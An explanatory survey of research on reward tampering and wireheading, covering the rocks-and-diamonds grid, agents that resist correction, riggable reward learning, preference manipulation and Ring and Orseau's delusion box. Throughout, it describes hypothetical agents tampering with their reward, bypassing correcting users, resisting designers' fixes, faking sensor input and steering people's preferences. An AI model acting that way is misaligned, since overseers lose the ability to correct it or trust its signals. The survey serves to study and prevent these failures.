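Everitt and colleagues put five agent designs into the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where two tiles switch the settings that determine what earns reward. One design switches the settings for its own benefit, another avoids the user who would correct the settings, and the other three do what the designer intended. All five face the same grid, so they behave differently only because they maximise different things.

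### A decision process with a modifiable reward function

The model takes a Markov decision process and separates the reward function from the rest of the world's state. S_t is the state at step t and A_t is the action. Θ_t stands for the settings of the implemented reward function at step t, and Θ* for the settings that would express what the designer wants. A fixed formula R turns a state and some settings into a number, which gives two rewards at every step:

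observed reward: R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward: R(S_t; Θ*)

The implemented settings change from one step to the next with probability

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t).

The implemented settings depend on the intended settings Θ* because a user who knows the task may correct the implemented ones. They also depend on the action A_t because the agent may change them too. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented settings by breaking the designer's conditions. In the grid, these conditions are to stay off the setting tiles and not to bypass the user.

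At step k of an episode with m steps, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m).

In this sum, the reward for each future state depends on the settings in force at that time. The causal influence diagram therefore has two paths from the agent's action to its reward, one through the next state, as the designer intended, and one through the next settings. Everitt and colleagues use the second path to derive their Claim 1, that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that in turn raises its observed reward. The agent would have no instrumental goal to tamper if the function already gave every state the maximum reward, since changing it could not raise the reward further.

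In the grid, Θ_t is the pair of settings for diamonds and rocks, which start reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The agent starts next to a wall, with the user's tile just below it, so the direct route to the objects crosses that tile, and crossing it corrects both settings. The agent can also take a detour around the user.

The standard agent can bring both settings to +1 by avoiding the user and flipping the diamond setting, or by letting the user correct both and then flipping the rock setting back. Once it has pushed the diamond and one rock into the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, but the intended reward is 0.

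### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter doubt that locking away or encrypting the reward function would stop a sufficiently capable agent from tampering with it. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, they instead change what the agent maximises.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem while designing the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Since the reward function is part of the code, the program could in principle rewrite that as well. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the agent evaluate simulated futures with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for "reward function". It changes only the settings in the standard agent's sum:

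R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The agent at step k cannot alter Θ_k, because those settings were in place before it acted. Flipping a tile changes only later settings, which no longer appear in the sum. This requires the agent to have query access to the reward function, meaning it can evaluate the function on imagined states, whereas a standard agent only receives rewards as they arrive.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in an earlier version of the grid, borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the agent changes the rules by pushing words. The agent initially received reward for diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds, and pushing one word switched the reward to rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent learned to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area,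 and it maximised the estimate for whichever object the reward description currently named. It did not tamper with the reward, and it received less observed reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

The experiment confirms that changing the objective has the expected effect, but the designers had made the problem easy. They knew that the reward could only be for rocks or diamonds, so they could train one estimate for each. A reward function with millions of settings would have too many possibilities for this approach.

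### Agents that foresee a change of objective

If the settings change during an episode, a current-RF agent's objective changes with them. The agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then push the same rocks out again to make room for diamonds. An agent could either plan for this time-inconsistency or disregard it.

AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a well-known argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that self-improvement would lead almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function plays the role of a reward function here. In a talk on the same subject, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and picks up the goal of burning them, perhaps at the suggestion of an arsonist. It would then work against everything it had previously tried to achieve. An agent that can foresee such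 a change has a reason to prevent it, whatever its original goal.

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that can change its reward function by treating its selves at different steps as separate players. The first player's action can affect the reward function's next settings, which determine what the second player pursues. The second player's actions then affect later states, which the first player judges by the original settings. They call this agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. Their Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions about the reward function, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for the reward function is to preserve it.

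In the grid, this agent takes the detour around the user, stays off both setting tiles and gathers rocks. It never flips a setting, but it has tampered by the definition above because it bypassed the user. Omohundro's argument usually reassures people who worry about agents rewriting their own goals, but here it explains why the agent would keep a goal that was wrong from the start.

### Agents that ignore it

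In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that people could safely interrupt. Their algorithms maximised a hypothetical objective that left out how an interruption would affect later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to changes in the reward function. Their TI-ignoring agent chooses its action as if it would also control all its later actions and use them to pursue its current objective. In reality, its later actions follow whatever reward function is in place at the time.

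The diagram of this objective has no path from later settings of the reward function to the rewards the agent is now maximising. By Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent therefore has no instrumental goal to influence its implemented reward function. This claim requires only two of the three assumptions behind Claim 2.

In the grid, this agent sets out to collect rocks and takes the direct route, which crosses the user's tile. The user corrects the settings, and from the next step on the agent gathers diamonds, as the designer wanted. This good result depends partly on the layout, because the agent is indifferent to correction and would not go out of its way to be corrected. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would leave the settings as they were and collect rocks. For the same reason, it would not walk around a setting tile on its route, even though stepping on it would change what it does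 next.

The TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, while the TI-ignoring agent leaves the user free to change it, so the better choice depends on which of these matters more to the designer. The TI-ignoring agent is also simpler to program because it only compares plans under its current reward function. The TI-considering agent has to predict how its reward function will change and work out the best action at each step, starting from the last. The training algorithm may determine which kind of agent results without anyone choosing, since Eric Langlois and Everitt's work suggests that some common learning algorithms naturally take modification into account and others ignore it.

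### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already proved results of this kind in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, for a more powerful agent that can completely rewrite its utility function at every step. Each action consists of a move in the world and a choice of the agent's next utility function, u. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor.

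One example is a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface and receives reward for making legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to the constant 1, so every position, won or lost, then has the highest possible utility.

Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of a plan. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions from the policy it will have after the modification.

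Suppose γ is 0.9, the program earns 0.5 per step on average while it plays to win, and it would earn 0.1 per step by its original standard if it stopped trying. A constant utility of c per step totals c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c. The three agents value the options as follows.

| Agent | Utility function used for the future | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | 5 | 10 |
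| Ignorant | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because setting its utility to 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the most any plan can be worth. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep playing good chess either way. The realistic agent values using the bug at 0.5 for the current step plus a discounted 0.1 for every later step, a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

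Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove each of these results in general. For realistic agents, they show that if the first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every policy the agent later switches to also acts optimally by that function. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering handing control to a policy that would respond badly to some observation. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so the handover has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent would not choose it.

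Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only when that strictly increases the value of its policy. This result depends heavily on the requirement of a strict increase, since even an ignorant agent would never change if it broke ties in favour of staying the same. In the later theorem, the agent can break ties in any way and still makes only harmless modifications, such as switching to faster code that makes equally good choices. But the theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a new policy may behave badly in situations that its own actions prevent.

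The 2016 and 2021 papers describe much the same agents under different names. The realistic agent is the TI-considering agent, the ignorant agent plans the way the TI-ignoring agent does, and the hedonistic agent resembles the standard reinforcement learner. The papers differ on whether the ignorant agent's indifference to modification is a fault. The 2016 paper treats it as one, because an agent that sees no harm in modifying itself might damage its own circuits by accident. The 2021 paper treats it as a reason to prefer the design when users need to make corrections. Both assessments are right, because the agent will not resist a change from any source.

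The 2016 paper also describes how a realistic agent might do more than protect a good goal. If the utility function contains a mistake, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix it. If the designers want the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run, the agent may also remove its own tendency to explore.

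### Three assumptions and how they fail

The guarantee for TI-considering agents rests on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

**Private.** The implemented reward function affects the state of the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people or machines can inspect the function and react to it. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an example from conflicts between agents. An agent might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and then show the new function to its rivals. Because the threat is now credible, the rivals leave the agent alone, and it may do better by its original utility function than if it had made no change. Omohundro also mentions that an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of storage might delete the parts it does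 not expect to need and use the space for something else. In the grid, the assumption would fail if a gate in front of the rocks opened only when the diamond setting was +1, because an agent that wanted rocks would then have a reason to flip that setting.

The settings are assumed to be **uninformative**, meaning that they carry no information about how the world will change beyond what the current state and action provide. If a user knows that one of the rocks is about to roll away and adjusts the settings in response, the agent could learn about the rock by provoking a correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that a TI-considering agent might modify its reward function just to see how the user reacts. The TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption, because it plans as if its later selves would never see the later settings.

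The **state-based** assumption is that the reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is in place at the time. One of Omohundro's odd cases breaks this assumption with a utility function equal to the total time for which the function stored in the agent has the value zero. An agent maximises this utility function by replacing it with one that is always zero. A well-meaning designer could also break the assumption in the grid, for example by giving the agent a bonus whenever the diamond setting is +1. The agent would then have a reason to flip the setting itself.

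Omohundro presented his cases as rare exceptions to a general drive. The diagram turns them into a checklist, and the first item seems the hardest to satisfy outside a toy world. A reward program running on a computer uses power and storage and may be open to inspection, so it is never perfectly private. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions often won't hold completely and suggest judging the consequences case by case.

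People who discussed wireheading on AI safety forums had known the basic remedy, evaluating plans with one's current goals, for about a decade, and some complained that the paper takes many pages to formalise a simple idea. They have a point about originality, since Everitt and colleagues say that earlier literature already contained most of the designs. But the remedy does not settle whether an agent will let a user change its goals. The model shows that this depends on a further choice about time-inconsistency. Omohundro's informal argument leaves out this choice because it assumes that the agent plans around its own future changes. The model also separates assumptions that the 2016 paper had combined under the name "modification independence", and shows that one of the two agents does not need one of them.

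### Learning the intended reward

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but does not prepare for them. For example, it may destroy every diamond on its way to the rocks, one step before the user tells it that the goal was diamonds. An agent that expects to learn more about its task could avoid this, provided it cannot influence what it learns.

The first such design in the paper is direct learning. The agent maximises the intended reward R(S_t; Θ*) from the beginning. It does not know Θ*, so it starts with a probability for each possible version and revises these probabilities as the user provides data, following Bayes' rule:

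P(Θ* | states, data, actions) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(states, data | Θ*, actions).

The last factor is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if a given version of the task were the right one. The agent cannot tamper with Θ*, because Θ* is a fact about the user, not a program the agent can reach. The agent could still influence the data, but Claim 4 is that the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. The claim needs the same three assumptions as before, applied to the data instead of the settings.

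In the grid, suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks. Collecting one object of either kind without asking has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. If the agent visits the user first, it can collect the right kind for a value of 1. So if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the designer added an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would not revise its beliefs based on that source.

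This design would fail if a programmer took a small shortcut and had the agent evaluate every plan using its best estimate of Θ* from the data so far. That agent would be TI-ignoring. It would see no value in visiting the user because its plans would leave out everything it might learn there. To avoid this, the agent has to evaluate each imagined future with the beliefs it would have at the end of that future.

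The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer picks a simple, fixed "safe policy" that influences the user as little as possible. The agent then maximises R(S_t; Θ̃_t), where S_t is the state that its own actions bring about and Θ̃_t is the settings that would have been in place if it had followed the safe policy from the start. The agent's actual actions cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy. Claim 5 is that, under the three original assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

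In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can work out that, under this policy, the settings would have ended up rewarding diamonds. It then gathers diamonds, whatever the real settings are.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a more everyday case. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. It also loses a point each time it asks for identification, and each time a human's spot check catches it assigning a wristband wrongly. Spot checks cover only one guest in a hundred, so the robot gives everybody a wristband to serve more drinks. The remedy is to reward it for serving people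 who *would* have a wristband if it had always checked identification. Always checking would be a bad policy, with an average score of −1 per guest, but it works well as a standard because only adults would end up with a wristband. The robot then judges guests by their looks, without checking identification, and gives wristbands and drinks only to those it believes are adults.

### When can an agent steer what it learns?

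Both designs are meant to stop the agent from choosing its own reward function while appearing to learn it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two versions of this requirement. In its example, a child asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the first answer as a reward function. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, because a successful banker gets 10 and a successful doctor gets 1.

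A learning process, ρ, gives a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent also has prior beliefs, ξ, about which environment μ it lives in. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The environment alone then determines which reward function is right, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. The process has this property if the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know what they will say, because asking either parent only reveals which kind of family it is.

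The weaker property, unriggability, requires that at every point the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's current beliefs about the environment equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, no matter how it acts.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between "banker" and "doctor". The process is unriggable because the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. For the process to be uninfluenceable, the rule η would have to make both careers certainly right in this family, which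 no rule can do. The child's choice of parent therefore partly determines the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues give an example of an unriggable process that an agent can still exploit. A coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program should then try to win for its own side. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded for a white win when it plays black and for a black win when it plays white. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps the reward functions and then loses to get the reward.

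Everitt and colleagues blur the distinction between unriggable and uninfluenceable learning processes. They describe the goal as making the expected output of the learning process independent of the agent's actions, and say that Armstrong and colleagues call such processes uninfluenceable. But that description fits unriggable processes, and the chess program shows why a designer should require more than unriggability.

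Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided that one may enlarge the set of possible environments and choose the reward functions freely. The new reward functions can be strange. In the coin-toss family, the replacement process makes the correct reward 1½ times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's if both parents favour banking, and half of each if they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages the two cases and gets exactly the banker's reward. The two processes therefore lead to the same best policy, but the theorem does not make the original process a sensible way of finding out what anyone wants.

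Riggable learning processes can lead to self-defeating behaviour. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. The child asks her anyway and gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, because asking the father would lead to 1 as a doctor. Yet this choice is worse by every reward function the child could end up with, since a banker and a doctor would both prefer the history without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that if the process is riggable, there is always some relabelling of its reward functions that leads to one.

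They also trained agents on a small grid with the father one square west of the start, the mother two squares east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent stays undecided and counts half of each reward. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it treats what she would say as correct. Both agents' scores in the table use that standard.

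| Agent's beliefs about the parents | What the ordinary learner does | Its average reward | Counterfactual agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
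| They agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but must hear her answer before it counts. In the second, it avoids asking because it knows that asking would leave it with the less rewarding career, and it calculates the value of this plan as 4.9. In the third, it picks the father because he is closer.

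The comparison is somewhat circular, because the experimenters built the correct answer into the counterfactual agent. If the father's answer had been correct, the ordinary learner would have done better in the third case. The results are better evidence for the pathologies than for the proposed fix, which depends on someone choosing a good default policy.

### What each design costs

The TI-considering agent resists correction, while the TI-ignoring agent does not, because it doesn't look ahead. The learning agents look ahead but have no reason to protect a mistaken reward function. They can still fail to obey in other ways.

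A direct learning agent depends on an accurate likelihood. It never observes Θ* or the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's data relates to them, and the designer has to specify the relationship in advance. One common assumption is that the user acts roughly rationally in pursuit of the task. This assumption doesn't help the agent interpret data it has corrupted, because a deceived or pressured user may not act rationally. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative and carry on.

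The counterfactual agent avoids this problem if the user's correction process works the same way in the real world and the imagined one, because the agent can then learn that process from experience. However, it may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. In the concert example, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the method is no use to people who want control over the robot in the real world. Both kinds of learner can also require a lot of computation.

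Claims 4 and 5, unlike Claim 3, do not rule out an incentive for a learning agent to seek more information about the task. This is usually welcome, as when the agent in the grid goes straight to the user. But the claims do not limit how the agent gets the information, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The agent could still extract the answer faster than the user would like, even though an uninfluenceable process prevents it from choosing that answer.

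Armstrong and colleagues argue that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal beforehand. Even "ask a parent" requires them to define asking and parent. As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues propose making a learning agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. The agent would plan for what it might learn but would have no reason to stop the user from replacing the process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a process that always returns the present reward function, which would make the agent an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

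### When the reward function is a person's preferences

In the grid, someone can identify the correct settings. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases where a person changes and it may be unclear which version of that person is right. They write θ_t for the person's cognitive state at step t, which determines how the person evaluates what the system does.

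The counterpart of the standard agent maximises each step's reward as the person judges it at that step. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, so the system receives −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives the same action +100 each time. If the system plans over three or more steps, it always converts him.

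The obvious remedy is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, an approach that Carroll and colleagues compare to that of Everitt and colleagues. This works if Bob starts out disliking conspiracies, but if he already believes in them, the system keeps showing them to him and would convert him back if he recovered. A current-RF agent avoids part of this problem because it adopts new preferences as soon as they are in place. But Carroll and colleagues warn that regular updates may not be enough, since a person kept in one state of mind may keep endorsing it.

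Evaluating a system by the person's original preferences also does not stop it from changing the person. Their other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he dislikes the life, and by his new preferences every further step of it is worth −10. The system keeps encouraging him because it is still evaluated by his original preferences. His change of preferences is a side effect of making him a poet and does not help the system reach its goal, so an analysis that looks only for instrumental goals would miss it. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader test, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

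Judging the system by the preferences Derek would have had if it had done nothing does not protect him either. He would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so by that standard the system should still push him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their own most careful proposal allows only policies that the person would prefer to inaction in every cognitive state he could reach. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

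## Agents that can falsify what their reward function sees

An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but it may still have a reason to feed the function false information. The camera robot, for example, covers its lens without touching the program that turns the camera's output into a reward. In 2011, Ring and Orseau modelled this input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a device they call the delusion box. They note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would use the box too, despite its protection against harmful changes to its own goals.

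### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Such an agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives each one a prior probability, and discards those that its experience contradicts. The total prior probability of the programs that fit a history h of actions and observations is ρ(h). A utility function u assigns a number to each history, and a horizon function w sets the weight of each future step. At time t, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

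w(t, t) u(h_t) + w(t, t+1) u(h_{t+1}) + …,

where h_k is the history up to step k. No computer could run this agent exactly, but it shows what a perfect maximiser of a given utility function would do.

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent issues an ordinary action and a small program, d_t. The world responds to the action with an observation oᵉ_t, and the agent receives

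o_t = d_t(oᵉ_t).

At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. The program is not an input to the world, so the box affects only what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

| Agent | What earns utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in the latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
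| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to fake those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out candidate programs, with u(h) = −ρ(h) | Not consistently |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability P to having a delusion box, and that if the box exists, the agent could earn an average reward of r̄ without using it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), because a world without a box pays at most 1. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values. This threshold is about 0.67 when r̄ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9.

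*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements computable approximations of such agents that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent searches a grid for a reward dispenser. A special tile lets it alter its sensors so that every observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until the tile comes within that range, then heads straight for it. Afterwards, every action gives the maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Its objective is the same throughout, so it behaves well at first only because its planning horizon is short.

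The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence that the box exists before using it. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so the threshold depends on how many steps it saves by faking success instead of achieving it. If three false observations would satisfy the goal and actually achieving it takes ten steps, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly, since it would make errors predicting observations of a complicated world. The knowledge-seeking agent has a motive to leave its observations unaltered, because they let it rule out more candidate environments. Output from a program it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau make this last argument for an agent that already knows the true environment, and expect one that is still learning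 to behave similarly. They present all these results as "statements" with "arguments" because some of the reasoning is not a full proof.

Some agents lose more information than others when they use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations, so they no longer see it. This matters if the world can harm them, a possibility Ring and Orseau add by letting the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that repeats one action and sets its own reward to 0. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent then receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original program survives, so it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The prediction-seeking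 agent also needs to survive, but watching for danger exposes it to observations it may fail to predict.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and noise

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard replies in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers want a remedy that works for agents with many different tasks.

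The agent is also vulnerable to noise. Because its utility is −ρ(h), it gains from any improbable observation, even an uninformative one. A surprise always rules out some possible environments when the world is deterministic, but it may not when the world is random. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts such agents from working out which environment they are in. Aslanides compares the result to endless fascination with a detuned television.

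A later design instead rewards the agent for reducing the entropy of its beliefs, which measures their uncertainty. Static on a screen is improbable but doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the world, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Aslanides compared the designs on a ten-by-ten grid where the dispenser was the only source of randomness. With the more flexible of two world models, the information-seeking agent explored an average of nearly 99 percent of the grid in 200 steps, compared with 87 percent for the better of two surprise-seeking agents.

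The problem also affects practical systems that learn through curiosity. According to *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), unpredictable parts of the environment often attract these systems, which can also produce the noise themselves. A delusion box that could generate random noise would therefore also attract a surprise-seeking agent. Ring and Orseau's box cannot generate random noise, because it runs an ordinary program that the agent has chosen and could predict.

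### Reward, observations or the state of the world

The agents that use the box all have utility functions that depend only on what reaches their senses. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a person the most pleasant delusions in exchange for being useless to the real world. An agent that maximises reward would enter the machine, but one that cares about the state of the world would not. No agent has direct access to that state, but only to its own history, so a designer must decide what to compute from that history.

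One answer comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, who proposed agents called observation-utility maximisers. These agents evaluate the entire history of actions and observations with a utility function U of their own, and choose the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | past, a) U(h),

where the sum runs over complete histories. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also evaluates a history, but only the observations in it. It therefore assigns the same utility to reaching the goal and to faking the same observations with the box. Dewey's U also takes the actions into account, so it can assign a low value to any history in which the agent programmed the box. The designer then has to write a function that recognises every action of this kind.

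Dewey also considered agents that learn which utility function is right. Such a value learner maximises

Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h),

where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything in the history. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. The right destination depends on what the drone learns about the person. But if the drone can influence that evidence, it may do better by making the nearer destination look right. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies when agents choose their own values in this way.

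### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. The model q₀ is the program q that best explains the history, meaning the one with the highest value of P(h | q) ρ(q). It has internal states of its own, and z stands for one possible sequence of them. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_{q₀}(h, z).

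The agent thus infers what has probably been happening in the world and assigns value to that. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. They are out of sight, and because he cannot hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He judges from his mental model of them that they are reasonably happy, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model less accurate.

In one of his two formal examples, a variable in the world is either true or false and takes a new random value every four steps. The agent observes the variable and earns 1 whenever the guess it made one step earlier matches the current value. It can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it observes. With the box off, it guesses correctly on three of every four steps and has a 50% chance on the step when the value is redrawn, so it averages 0.875. With the box always on, it loses track of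 the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

A prediction-seeking agent in the same world would switch the box on and earn 1 at every step, because its utility depends on the observation and not on the variable behind it. Hibbard's agent has to learn that this variable exists independently of what it observes. It can do this by switching the box on for a step or two and then off again. The observation returns to its earlier value, so something outside the agent must have stored that value. Hibbard gives the agent a separate training objective for this learning phase, before it starts using the model-based utility.

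Hibbard's other example uses a variable that the agent never observes and has to infer from two others. Each step has a 1 percent chance of an unpredictable change, so the agent must keep observing to estimate the variable well. Hibbard acknowledges that the incentive to keep observations accurate depends on this randomness. In a deterministic world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model could predict everything without observing, so it would no longer have that incentive.

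The harder problem in practice is writing a utility function for a model that does not exist yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a description and pictures of a person called John Smith, and defining utility as 1 when he is healthy. After learning its model, the agent has to find the part that matches the description. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that a bad model causes much simpler failures than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply about errors in the model, but the designer still has to locate "healthy" in the model even when it is perfectly accurate.

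### Learning utility from a reward that may be false

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the main convenience of reinforcement learning, that a person can reward good results without writing a utility function over states. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, u*.

The model covers a single action. The action a leads to a state s, and a judge who sees that state issues the intended reward, ř = u*(s). The agent receives the observed reward

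r = d_s(ř),

where d_s is the self-delusion function, which describes what the sensors do to the reward in state s. If the sensors are honest, r equals ř. If the agent has fixed them to show 1, r is 1 whatever the judge decides.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(s | a) and B(r | s) predict the next state and the observed reward, including any effect of altered sensors. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. It implies a prediction C(r | s) for the reward that honest sensors would show, which is the total probability of the utility functions that assign r to state s. The value of an action is

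V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s).

By itself, this leaves the agent with the same incentives as an ordinary reward maximiser. After observing reward r in state s, the agent keeps only the utility functions that give s the value r, so its expected utility is always r.

Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose on purpose. The program considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The first, which is correct and has probability ⅔, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second assigns +1. If the program loses and sets its sensors to show a reward of 1, it concludes that losing was good, since only the second function fits the evidence. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

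Their remedy is to restrict the agent to consistency-preserving actions. An action a is consistency-preserving if, for every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) in every state s with B(s | a) > 0.

In other words, the agent must assign the same probabilities to the rewards it will see as it would if its sensors were unaltered. The chess program's plan fails this test. With unaltered sensors, a loss would bring +1 with probability ⅓ and −1 with probability ⅔, but with the altered sensors the program is certain of seeing +1.

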